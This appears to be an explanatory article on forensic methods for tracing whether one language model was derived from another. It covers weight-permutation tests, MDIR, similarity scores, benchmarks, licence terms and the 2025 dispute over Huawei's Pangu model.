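# Digital forensics for machine-learning models: provenance, model theft and licence compliance

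## What does it mean for one model to be derived from another?

Investigators use digital forensics to find out where a machine-learning model came from when its publisher's account is missing or in doubt. They compare a suspect model, whose origin is uncertain, with a source model, whose owner wants to know whether someone copied it. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Building such a model from scratch costs millions of dollars, while adapting an existing one takes orders of magnitude less computation (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*). A start-up may therefore be tempted to download another company's model, adjust it, and say that it did all the work itself.

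Public records seldom settle whether one model was derived from another. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, lets publishers name a new model's parent on its description page. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that this entry is optional and that there is no mechanism to verify it. Wrong entries are often honest mistakes or omissions.

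### Weights, tokens and probabilities

A language model is a large mathematical function plus the numbers, called weights, that fix its behaviour. A developer sets the weights to random values, then adjusts them step by step over a huge body of text so that the function gets better at predicting what comes next. The layout of the function is called its architecture, and two models can share an architecture but have entirely different weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter or copy the model.

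The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into them. For any stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits *z* into probabilities for the next token:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The same question should get the same answer each time if the software always picks the most likely token, but answers vary if it draws at random according to the probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the passage. Researchers usually add up the logarithms of these probabilities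 instead, and call the sum the log-likelihood. It measures how expected a text is under a given model, and many forensic tests use it.

Some developers, such as Meta with Llama and Google with Gemma, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back.

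### How developers make new models from old ones

Fine-tuning is the most common way to derive one model from another. The developer trains an existing model's weights further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Variants that need less compute, such as LoRA, leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Continued pretraining also trains the existing weights further, but on a much larger scale. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llemma, whose developers trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of the tokens used to train Llama 2 itself. Llemma is still derived from Llama 2, although that much training changed a good deal.

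Other methods work on the weights more directly. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, so the result has more than one parent. Pruning removes or narrows layers to make a model smaller. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision to save memory. In upcycling, a developer copies parts of a smaller model to build a larger one, then trains the result further. The larger model is usually a "mixture of experts", in which only some of many parallel sub-networks run for each token.

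In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so no weights need to be copied. The outputs may be the teacher's full table of probabilities at each token or just the text of its answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, by Xu, Robey and colleagues, notes that language models are usually distilled the second way, through generated data. This is also easier than training from scratch, because the developer spends less effort collecting data and each example provides a better training signal.

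A model can be derived from others both by inheriting weights and by distillation, in which it learns from a teacher model's outputs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) relates Meta's account that the company made the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling. Comparing weights can detect the pruning, but the method was not designed to detect the teacher.

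### Three wrongs that need different proof

An accusation of "stealing a model" can refer to at least three kinds of conduct, and evidence that would settle whether one of them occurred may be nearly useless for another.

The plainest case is copying secret weights. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, recount that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed it was an internal model, leaked by an employee of a business partner. An owner in this position has to show that the suspect model's weights came from its own and that nobody had permission to take them. Shared ancestry can make the first harder to show. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights that Miqu descends from Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download. A later model might therefore resemble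 Miqu because both descend from Llama 2, even if nobody used the leaked file to make it.

Training on a model's answers against its terms of use is a different kind of breach, because the customer was entitled to receive the answers but broke a promise about how to use them. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, in the newsletter legallayer, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI among the providers whose terms forbid customers from using outputs to build a competing model. The terms for Google models on the data platform Databricks contain a comparable ban on developing "a similar or competing product or service". To prove a breach, the provider must show that its model's answers were used to train the other model, even though the two models' weights may have nothing in common. The provider must also identify which version of its model produced the answers, because the terms can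 differ between versions. Meta states that the licences of Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred the use of outputs to train other models, whereas those from Llama 3.1 onwards allow it with attribution.

The remaining wrong is breaking the conditions on which an owner gave away a model's weights. In 2024 the team behind Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the open model from which they had made it. Xu and colleagues report that the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model after public scrutiny. Copying is lawful in such cases, so the owner must prove both that the new model was derived from theirs and that the other side broke a specific condition. For example, Meta's Llama 3.2 licence requires anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model, and distributes the result, to begin the new model's name with "Llama".

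### Definitions of derivation

Researchers do not agree on what they are testing for. Zhu and colleagues at Stanford treat two models as independent if each began from its own random starting weights, even if both trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other. They chose this definition because they wanted a question that weights alone can answer, and random starting values make an exact statistical test possible.

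Cisco, the networking company, came to the problem from licence compliance and security, and in 2026 published a definition that it calls the Model Provenance Constitution. Two models share provenance if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them, and the company counts distillation from a teacher as an indirect form of such descent. It rules out a number of lookalikes. Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch, so there is no link. Nor is there one between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, for all that they share a maker and a name. (Names are a poor guide in general: the small Llama 3.2 models do descend from a larger Llama.)

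*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same constitution, specifies that formal distillation creates a provenance link, but that training on synthetic data alone, meaning data that another model generated, currently does not. This boundary is awkward because developers mostly distil language models by training them on generated data. Cisco acknowledges this, listing synthetic data among the practices that make the boundary unclear and may require revision.

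Contract drafters can define derivation however they like. In Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, "Model Derivatives" include any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. Ogawa and colleagues use a narrow definition. They count only fine-tuning and leave out merging, because a model with two parents does not fit into the family trees they want to reconstruct.

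| Definition | Fine-tuning | Merging | Formal distillation | Training on generated text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogawa and colleagues | derived | outside the scope | not treated | not treated |
| Zhu and colleagues | not independent | not independent | independent | independent |
| Cisco | linked | linked | linked | not linked |
| Google's Gemma terms | derivative | derivative | derivative, if the aim is similar performance | derivative, if the aim is similar performance |

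Suppose a laboratory starts from random weights and trains a model on a million answers from Gemma 2, hoping to match it. A Stanford-style test should find the model independent, and it is also independent under Cisco's definition. Under Google's terms, however, it is a derivative and carries the resulting obligations. All three results can be correct, so calling the model independent means little without stating which definition is in use. Legislators have also changed their treatment of distillation. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful models, covered any model that a developer derived from a "frontier model" by distillation, but the amended version dropped that clause.

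A model may also have more than one ancestor, because it may result from a chain of fine-tunes or a merger of models. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a set of ancestors instead of a single parent. Their definition covers fine-tuning, quantisation and changes of architecture, which they group under the loose term "lighter customizations".

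### What the investigator can see

An investigator who has the suspect model's weights has white-box access and can compare the two models number by number. The weights are the most informative evidence but often the hardest to get, because the models most worth suspecting may run only on their owners' servers.

The next level down is access to probabilities, which Ogawa and colleagues call gray-box access. The investigator supplies a question and an answer, and reads off the probability of each token in that answer. Commercial APIs may offer less. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a programming guide the company has since archived, describes an API that returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model itself produced, along with at most five alternatives at each position. An investigator who wants the probability of some other text has to find another way to get it.

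Black-box access, in the strict sense, means that a tester can only send text to a model and read the text it returns. Nikolić and colleagues note that the tester can still work out the most likely next token by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers.

Sometimes an investigator cannot query the suspect model and has only text they have found, such as the posts of a social-media account. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, call this the observational setting. It is harder than when the model can be queried, because anyone who can query a model can also generate text from it, on prompts they choose.

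An investigation may proceed in stages. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical owner who first compares the models' behaviour without access to the suspect model's weights, then requests those weights through legal channels once the suspicion is strong enough.

### The logic of a test

Any two language models resemble each other to some degree, so an investigator can use a hypothesis test to judge whether a particular resemblance is significant. The test starts from a null hypothesis, the innocent explanation, which here is usually that the two models are independent. The investigator then measures something that tends to be higher for related models, such as the share of prompts on which both give the same next token. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as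 the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose the investigator can produce 999 artificial comparisons that would be statistically interchangeable with the real one if the models were independent. If the real comparison scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, the lowest possible with that number of comparisons. To get the tiny p-values that appear in some papers, researchers need a formula for the measurement's distribution under the null hypothesis that the models are independent.

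The investigator also fixes a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. At that threshold, a valid test will wrongly flag up to one in twenty independent pairs, so someone who checks a suspect against 400 unrelated models can expect up to 20 false positives. A p-value of 0.05 also does not mean there is a 95% probability that the suspect was copied. That probability depends on how common copying is among the models under test.

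A false negative is a derived model that passes as independent. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, somebody fine-tunes a model and then shuffles the order of its internal units. The shuffling does not change the model's answers, but it can defeat a test that assumes the order is intact. A high p-value therefore does not prove that a model is independent.

Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on who is asking. Cisco labels doubtful pairs independent, reasoning that a false positive can lead directly to a licensing accusation, while later audits may still catch a false negative. Nikolić and colleagues see harm in both errors. For example, a company that overlooks the descendants of a flawed model will leave them in service.

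The null hypothesis matters as much as the p-value because it determines what a rejection means. Zhu and colleagues test whether two sets of weights are independent. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a suspect model or text is independent of the source model's whole training run. Taken literally, a student model that learned from the source's answers fails that condition, whether or not the test is sensitive enough to detect it. Qiu and colleagues use the null hypothesis that all the candidate parents are equally close to the suspect. Given enough prompts, their method guarantees a chosen probability, such as 95%, that its list includes every true ancestor. Keeping unrelated models off the list also requires a clear gap in similarity between the true ancestors and the other candidates.

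Independence is also symmetrical. If a test rejects it, the suspect may come from the source, the source from the suspect, or both from a third model. Ogawa and colleagues argue that licence questions depend on which of these is true, and Shang and colleagues plan for a claimant who exploits the symmetry by presenting a close relative of someone else's model as that model's parent. To rule out the other two explanations, an owner needs evidence of direction, such as a reliable record of which model existed first.

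## Can derivation be proved from the weights?

An investigator who holds both sets of weights could start by measuring how far apart they are. The distance is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how far apart two unrelated models should be. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier researchers argued against using it because a model was sometimes further from its own fine-tune than from an unrelated model. Their own permutation test makes the distance usable by relying on the fact that reordering a neural network's internal units does not change what it computes.

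### Why the order of the units matters

Most of the models in their experiments share the design of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama, a stack of 32 layers with two parts each. The attention part carries information from one token to another. The other part, the MLP, works on one token at a time. It receives the token as a list of 4,096 numbers, computes 11,008 intermediate values from the list, and combines them into a new list of 4,096. Each intermediate value belongs to a hidden unit. For an input x,

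MLP(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The matrices G (the gate) and U (the up projection) have one row per hidden unit, and D has one column per hidden unit. σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies each unit's gate value by its up value.

If somebody swaps units 5 and 900 by swapping their rows in G and U and their columns in D, the MLP adds up the same contributions in a different order, and its output stays the same. This is true of any reordering of the units, and the number of possible orders for a single layer has nearly 40,000 digits.

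The random starting weights determine which of these orders a model ends up with. Training treats every position alike, so if a developer shuffled the starting weights and then trained in exactly the same way, the result would be the same model with its units shuffled. A unit that responds to closing brackets might therefore be at position 12 in one model and 8,341 in another, even if both developers used the same text. Fine-tuning adjusts units without moving them, so their order stays the same.

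One test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, one to one, and counts the pairs whose units are in the same position. If the models are independent, each unit has a 1 in 11,008 chance of being paired with the unit in its own position, so about one such pair is expected among all 11,008. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, there should be thousands.

### The permutation test

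The test turns this into a p-value in four steps.

1. Measure the similarity of the two models as they stand, for example by the distance between their weights (a smaller distance counts as more similar).
2. Shuffle the source model's units at random, moving the rows and columns together so that the shuffled copy still gives the same answers.
3. Measure the similarity again, and repeat with fresh shuffles until there are T of them.
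4. Rank the true value among the shuffled ones. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (T + 1).

If the models are independent, the source's training was exactly as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the source as the source itself. The true similarity is therefore equally likely to take any of the T + 1 ranks, and a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs one time in a hundred. Because the p-value is exact, the investigator doesn't need control models or a theory of how similar independent models should be.

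The test also stays exact whatever data the two developers trained on. In the proof, the training data is fixed and only the starting weights are random, so a shared corpus cannot produce extra false positives.

The proof makes two assumptions, both about the model whose units the investigator shuffles. Its starting weights must come from a distribution that favours no position, and its training rule must treat all units alike. The usual rules, such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam, do this, but a rule with a different learning rate for each position would not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, needs a more general proof, which Zhu and colleagues provide. Developers of language models have largely stopped using dropout. The proof assumes nothing about how the suspect model was trained, so an owner can rely on a low p-value without trusting the other side's account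 of its training. But the two models must share an architecture, or their units have no common order to compare.

### A faster version of the test

Shuffling is slow because the investigator would have to compare billions of weights about a million times to reach a p-value of one in a million. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by working out in advance the distribution of results that shuffling would produce.

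They compute the cosine similarity (how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between every row of U in one model and every row of U in the other. A standard algorithm for assignment problems then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Write π(i) for the position of unit i's partner. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to leaving everything in place:

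r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

If every unit pairs with the unit in the same position in the other model, r is 1. For independent models the pairing is random, so r is near zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(h − 1), where h is the number of units in the layer. For 11,008 units, that is 0.0095. At that size, even a correlation of 0.05 would have a p-value below one in ten million. The software calculates the p-value from a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom, which is a close approximation for so many units.

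Every layer has its own arbitrary order, so 32 layers give 32 independent p-values. Fisher's method combines them by adding up their logarithms, multiplying the sum by −2, and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom. Many moderately low p-values can give an extremely low combined p-value. The pairing can also use the units' activations, the values they take on some input text, instead of their weights.

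These tests were run on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. They found all 69 pairs that are related according to public documentation. The table gives some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from matching weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (the first Llama) | no | 0.98 | 0.60 |
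| Vicuna 1.1 | no | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Amber | no | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Open LLaMA | no | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Orca 2 | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 0.01. The true figures in the last column are too small for the software to store. Vicuna 1.5 descends from Llama 2, but Vicuna 1.1 does not, despite the shared name. Llemma is the hardest case in the table because it went through 750 billion tokens of further training, yet its order is still plainly that of Llama 2. Comparing next-token probabilities on the same pairs was much less useful, because by that measure Code Llama looked less like its parent than the unrelated Amber did.

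The same method settled the ancestry of Miqu, the 70-billion-parameter model that leaked from Mistral. The comparison with Llama 2 70B again gave a p-value too small to store, while two control models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin 70B, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. The test doesn't show which model came from which, but Meta trained Llama 2 itself and published it in July 2023, half a year before the leak, so the only sensible reading is that Miqu descends from Llama 2.

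### When somebody shuffles the units on purpose

The exact test fails if a thief shuffles the stolen model's hidden units. The matching step still finds each unit's counterpart, but the two are no longer in the same position, so the rank correlation drops to about zero and the p-value is no longer low enough to indicate derivation.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed an activation-matching test that ignores position. The investigator runs the same Wikipedia passages through both models, records each hidden unit's gate value and up value, and pairs the units across the models twice, once by gate values and once by up values. If one model comes from the other, both pairings should match the same units, even if a thief has reordered them, because anyone who reorders the rows of the gate matrix G must reorder the rows of the up matrix U in the same way or the model stops working. The rank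 correlation between the two pairings replaces the correlation with the original order.

The test's output is not guaranteed to be a valid p-value. It is a conjecture that nobody can reorder the gate projection without also reordering the up projection, and no theorem shows that the two pairings are unrelated when the models are independent. Shared data might lead both pairings to match the same units. The evidence that this does not happen is empirical. Over the 141 unrelated pairs of models, the output spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a real p-value would, and for every related pair it was practically zero.

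A stricter control used two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models that were as similar as independent models can be. They were trained on the same dataset and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the activation-matching test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last is a false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05. One such value among the experiment's sixteen (four tests at four checkpoints) is about what chance should produce, and it is far from the values for related models. But the values fell at every checkpoint, and 18 billion tokens is a tiny fraction of what a commercial model is trained on. A longer run would be useful before anyone relies on an intermediate value from this test.

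To imitate a more determined thief, one experiment replaced an MLP in Vicuna 1.5 with one twice as wide, gave it random starting weights, and trained it to reproduce the original's outputs. The experiment repeated this for each of the 32 layers, one at a time. The test still linked every retrained layer to Llama 2, with p-values too small to store. The activation-matching test can therefore detect a layer trained to do the same job in the same place, even if it contains no copied weights. The experiment never replaced all 32 layers at once, so it does not show that a full rebuild would leave a trace.

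The test gives up its guarantee but can compare models of different shapes, layer by layer. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues compared all 28 layers with all 32 of the larger model and could identify which ones Meta had kept. They also found that when Meta narrowed those layers, the 8,192 hidden units it kept came from throughout the original 14,336 rather than from the front of the list. For the hybrid model StripedHyena-Nous 7B, a search through individual matrices with the weight-matching statistic indicated that the embedding layer and some of the attention weights were shared with Mistral 7B. Such findings can matter to an owner who suspects partial reuse, which a single score for the whole model might hide.

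### MDIR: rotating one embedding table onto another

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from a different part of the model, the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In most cases their method, MDIR, needs only this matrix from each of the two models being compared. The table's columns are the model's channels, and their number, n, ranges from under a thousand in small models to several thousand in large ones.

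Let E and E′ be the two tables. If the models are related, E′ should equal E plus the changes from later training. If a thief has disguised the copy, E′ may also be rotated. MDIR finds the rotation (strictly an orthogonal matrix, which can include a reflection) that best maps one table onto the other. This rotation has a closed form. MDIR computes the n × n matrix E′ᵀE, factors it into a rotation and a stretch, and keeps the rotation, Ũ. When the tokenizers differ, MDIR uses only the tokens in both vocabularies.

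For related models with no disguise, Ũ should be close to the identity matrix, the rotation that leaves everything where it is. A natural measure of closeness is the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The identity has a trace of n, whereas a random rotation has a trace of about zero, give or take one, however large n is. To allow for a thief who has reordered the channels, MDIR searches for the permutation P that makes the trace of PŨᵀ as large as possible. With c for that largest trace, the p-value is at most about

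n! · exp(−c²/2)

The exponential is roughly the probability that a random rotation would reach a trace of c, and the factor n! corrects for trying every permutation. For n = 4,096, the bound drops below 1 only when the trace exceeds about 245. Related models often reach 0.4n, or 1,638 here, which gives a p-value of around 10 to the power of minus 570,000.

Zhang and Goldstein defend such extreme figures as an accurate measure of coincidence in a space with so many dimensions. The arithmetic is sound, but its null hypothesis, that Ũ is equally likely to be any rotation, requires a stronger assumption than the permutation test does. They prove that this hypothesis holds for an embedding table of fresh random numbers. For a trained table, the argument requires a training rule that treats all rotations alike. Adam, which most developers use, treats all reorderings alike but not all rotations.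 Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge this gap and point to how well the method works in practice. An expert witness would be wiser to say that the p-value is far below any threshold than to quote its exponent. This loses little, because every threshold from 0.001 down to about 10 to the power of minus 125,000 gave the same classifications on the benchmark in Zhang and Goldstein's main evaluation.

MDIR has performed well in practice. It connected Qwen1.5-MoE with the smaller Qwen model from which Alibaba upcycled it, and found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which two companies developed independently. A further experiment tested whether shared training data could trigger a match, using four small models trained from two random seeds on two datasets. Models with the same seed matched, while those with different seeds did not, even when they shared training data. The attention weights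 of the different-seed models did show some similar block patterns.

MDIR can also map layers between models. It indicates that the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B came from layers 0 to 5, every third layer from 8 to 29, and layers 30 and 31 of Llama 3.1 8B. For SOLAR 10.7B, it recovered the recipe in the developer's report, which was the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by the last 24. Unlike a p-value, a map like this can also hint at which model was derived from the other. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so 16 of them must occur twice in SOLAR, and it is hard to imagine someone first training a model with 16 duplicate layers and then extracting Mistral from it.

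### Similarity scores: HuRef, REEF and AWM

Other methods score the similarity of two models, and the investigator must decide how high a score indicates derivation. HuRef multiplies weight matrices from the attention and MLP parts in combinations that cancel out any reordering, then compares the products. Zhu and colleagues found other changes to the weights that evade HuRef while preserving the model's answers.

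REEF compares the models' internal activity instead of their weights. The investigator feeds the same 200 texts to both models and makes a table for each model showing how similar its internal responses are for every pair of texts. The investigator then compares the two tables using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). The approach works for models of different widths and still works after heavy fine-tuning. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that REEF still scored 0.996 between Llama 2 and Llemma, when the plain similarity of the weights had fallen to 0.505.

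But a high REEF score may be only weak evidence that one model derives from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that ordinary CKA can reach 0.976 for unrelated representations with 200 texts and 8,192 channels. In so many dimensions, 200 random points all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so any two tables of distances look alike. For pure noise, the score is roughly d/(d + n) with d channels and n texts, which here gives 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. A corrected version of CKA removes the bias. Zhang and Goldstein saw the same problem in real models, where REEF gave scores above 0.9 to some pairs of layers from Llama 3.1 8B and the unrelated Qwen3 8B.

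Unrelated models have a weight similarity close to zero, so Llemma's score of 0.505 indicates a relationship, even though it may look inconclusive. The permutation test on the same two models clearly confirms this. A raw score cannot be interpreted without knowing what unrelated models score.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in *AWM*. They concluded that a thief could change the embedding table and attention weights without spoiling the model only by rescaling, reordering or flipping the signs of channels, or by applying certain rotations inside each attention layer. AWM matches the columns of the two models' embedding tables to find the reordering and sign flips, undoes them, and then compares the attention matrices layer by layer using the corrected CKA, which rotations inside a layer do not affect. The comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics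 card.

In its own paper's test, AWM perfectly separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included pruned, upcycled and multimodal models, and one line of descent with 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, over seven times as many as Llemma had. Zero errors in 90 unrelated pairs doesn't establish the "near-zero" false-positive rate that the paper claims. The true rate could still be around 3%, which would be too high for someone screening thousands of models.

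### How the tests compare on LeaFBench

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common benchmark, LeaFBench, to make comparisons fairer, because researchers who choose their own test pairs can make their method look better than it is. The benchmark starts from seven foundation models of 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families. With their derivatives and variants, these make 149 model instances, covering 13 techniques. Some change the weights: instruction tuning, other fine-tuning, parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, quantisation, merging and distillation. Others change only how the model runs, such as system prompts, sampling settings and the retrieval of outside documents. Thirteen of the models serve as possible sources, and pairing each with all 149 instances gives 1,937 cases.

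The table shows Zhang and Goldstein's results for methods with access to the weights, next to the results on Zeng and colleagues' 150 pairs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fourth column gives the share of derived models that a method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs.

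| Method | What it compares | AUC, LeaFBench | Found at 1% false positives, LeaFBench | AUC, AWM's 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (TensorGuard) | how the weights would respond to small disturbances | 0.798 | 37.4% | not reported |
| REEF | internal activity on the same texts | 0.896 | 63.4% | 0.778 |
| HuRef | products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% | 0.957 |
| PDF | spread of the attention weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99.2% | not reported |
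| MDIR | rotation between embedding tables | 1.000 | 100% | not reported |
| AWM | attention weights after realignment | not reported | not reported | 1.000 |

Only REEF and HuRef have results on both sets. REEF scores lower than HuRef on both, and it drops further on the harder pairs. MDIR and AWM each have a perfect score, but on different tests, so the scores don't show which is better. PDF, the method behind the accusation against Huawei's Pangu model, has a high score here, but what it proves has been disputed.

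LeaFBench is also easier for weight tests than a real investigation would be. Some of its suspect models differ from the source only by a system prompt, which leaves the weights untouched, so any sensible comparison of the two files will match them. Tests on answers find these cases hard and score much lower on them. None of the benchmark's models has had its weights disguised. It also contains no pruned or upcycled models, so Zhang and Goldstein tested 25 further models of their own. MDIR cannot detect a distilled model that started from its own random weights, yet it made no mistakes on LeaFBench, so the distilled models there presumably inherited weights from the sources that the benchmark assigns to them.

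### What remains hard

Adding random noise to the weights does little to hide derivation. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights to Llama 3.2 3B, its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54% to 26%, about the score expected from guessing, while the trace stayed above 99% of its maximum. Replacing the embedding table hides derivation better, but further training can reverse the effect. They discarded the table of a small Qwen model with 896 channels, switched to another tokenizer and trained a new table from zeros along with the layers they had kept. After 1.64 billion tokens the trace was 94.5, below the roughly 102 needed for significance. By 3.28 billion tokens it had reached 179.6, well above that threshold, presumably because the inherited layers had pulled the new table back into the old arrangement. A thief who stopped training early would escape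 the embedding test, but a comparison of the inherited layers might still reveal the copying.

Rotating the whole model is a more serious threat, though researchers disagree about how serious. Zeng and colleagues argue that normalisation, a step that rescales each token's list of numbers, blocks almost everything except reordering, sign flips and rescaling. Zhang and Goldstein prove that it allows every rotation. Both can be right, because normalisation in practice also multiplies each channel by a learned factor, which interferes with rotation unless a thief first moves those factors into the neighbouring matrices. After such a rotation, MDIR would find no matching permutation in the embeddings. The MDIR paper says that this result does not rule out a relationship, and that the investigator should go on to the other layers with the estimated rotation. It also acknowledges that some combinations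 of changes might evade its current methods.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) observe in *modelDNA* that mainstream merging methods are close to weighted sums, which makes a merged model's parents easier to identify. Their tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of weights, always from the same positions, so the sample from a merged model is the same weighted sum of its parents' samples, and the tool can solve for the parents. It returns a calibrated probability, or no answer when the evidence is weak. This method cannot find a parent that contributed only outputs, because that parent's weights are not part of the sum. FuseLLM-7B, for example, combines Llama 2 with what it learned from the outputs of Open LLaMA and MPT. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its plain weight similarity was 0.9997 with Llama 2, 0.02 with Open LLaMA and zero with MPT. Their own method, which records how a model's attention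 shifts when one word of a prompt changes, gave the two teachers about 0.79, well above the 0.22 or less it gives to unrelated families but well below the 0.98 typical of direct descendants.

Some newer tests look for looser relationships than derivation, so their scores can mislead anyone who takes them as evidence of copying. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compare the overall size of the weight matrices from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs, their score distinguished models from the same product series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, from models by different makers. AWM could not do this, which they treat as a failing, but which is closer to a strength in a test for derivation. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 trained from separate starting weights are independent, and a test that rates them as similar is picking up their shared training recipe. It might also rate a rival's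 model as related if the rival had closely followed a published recipe.

Even a perfect weight test cannot rule out the innocent explanation that two developers happened to start from the same random weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong et al., 2026) found that the starting weights leave an identifiable trace that persists throughout training, and the experiment with four small models showed the same thing. Two developers who used the same published code, architecture and random seed would begin with identical weights, and the tests would correctly report that their models are not independent, though neither had taken anything from the other. This is unlikely for large models from different companies, because the hardware set-up often affects the starting weights too. An accused developer who offers this explanation can be asked for the seed and the code, which anyone can then use to generate the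 starting weights and check the claim.

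## What did the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model show?

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI compared the weights of two language models and accused Huawei of presenting another company's model as its own. The comparison was much cruder than the permutation test or MDIR, and its result does not prove the accusation. A month later, a researcher tested the same two models with MDIR and found much stronger evidence.

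### The accusation and the reply

*Pangu Pro MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025), a technical report from Huawei, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are active for any one token. According to the report, Huawei trained the model on 13 trillion tokens using about 4,000 of its own Ascend chips. US export restrictions limit Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's chips, and The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* explains that Huawei wanted to show that models trained on Ascend could compete with the world's best. A model with inherited weights would be weaker evidence of what the chips can do.

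Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The paper also alleged copyright violation and false statements in Huawei's technical report. Qwen2.5-14B's licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone build on the model if they keep its notices, so the accusation was mainly about hiding where the weights came from.

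Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab acknowledged that some basic components included code from other open-source language models, but said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright declarations in the files, according to Yushuo Zhang's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (2025), published by the news service Yicai.

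Online, people who read Pangu's released code also reported an Alibaba copyright notice in it, and an anonymous person who claimed to be a Huawei insider published a statement backing the accusation. The notice is as consistent with the lab's reply as with the accusation, because a developer can copy the code that defines an architecture, keep the notice as the licence requires, and still train the model from random starting weights. The insider's statement is hard to weigh because nobody can question an anonymous witness or check what they could have known.

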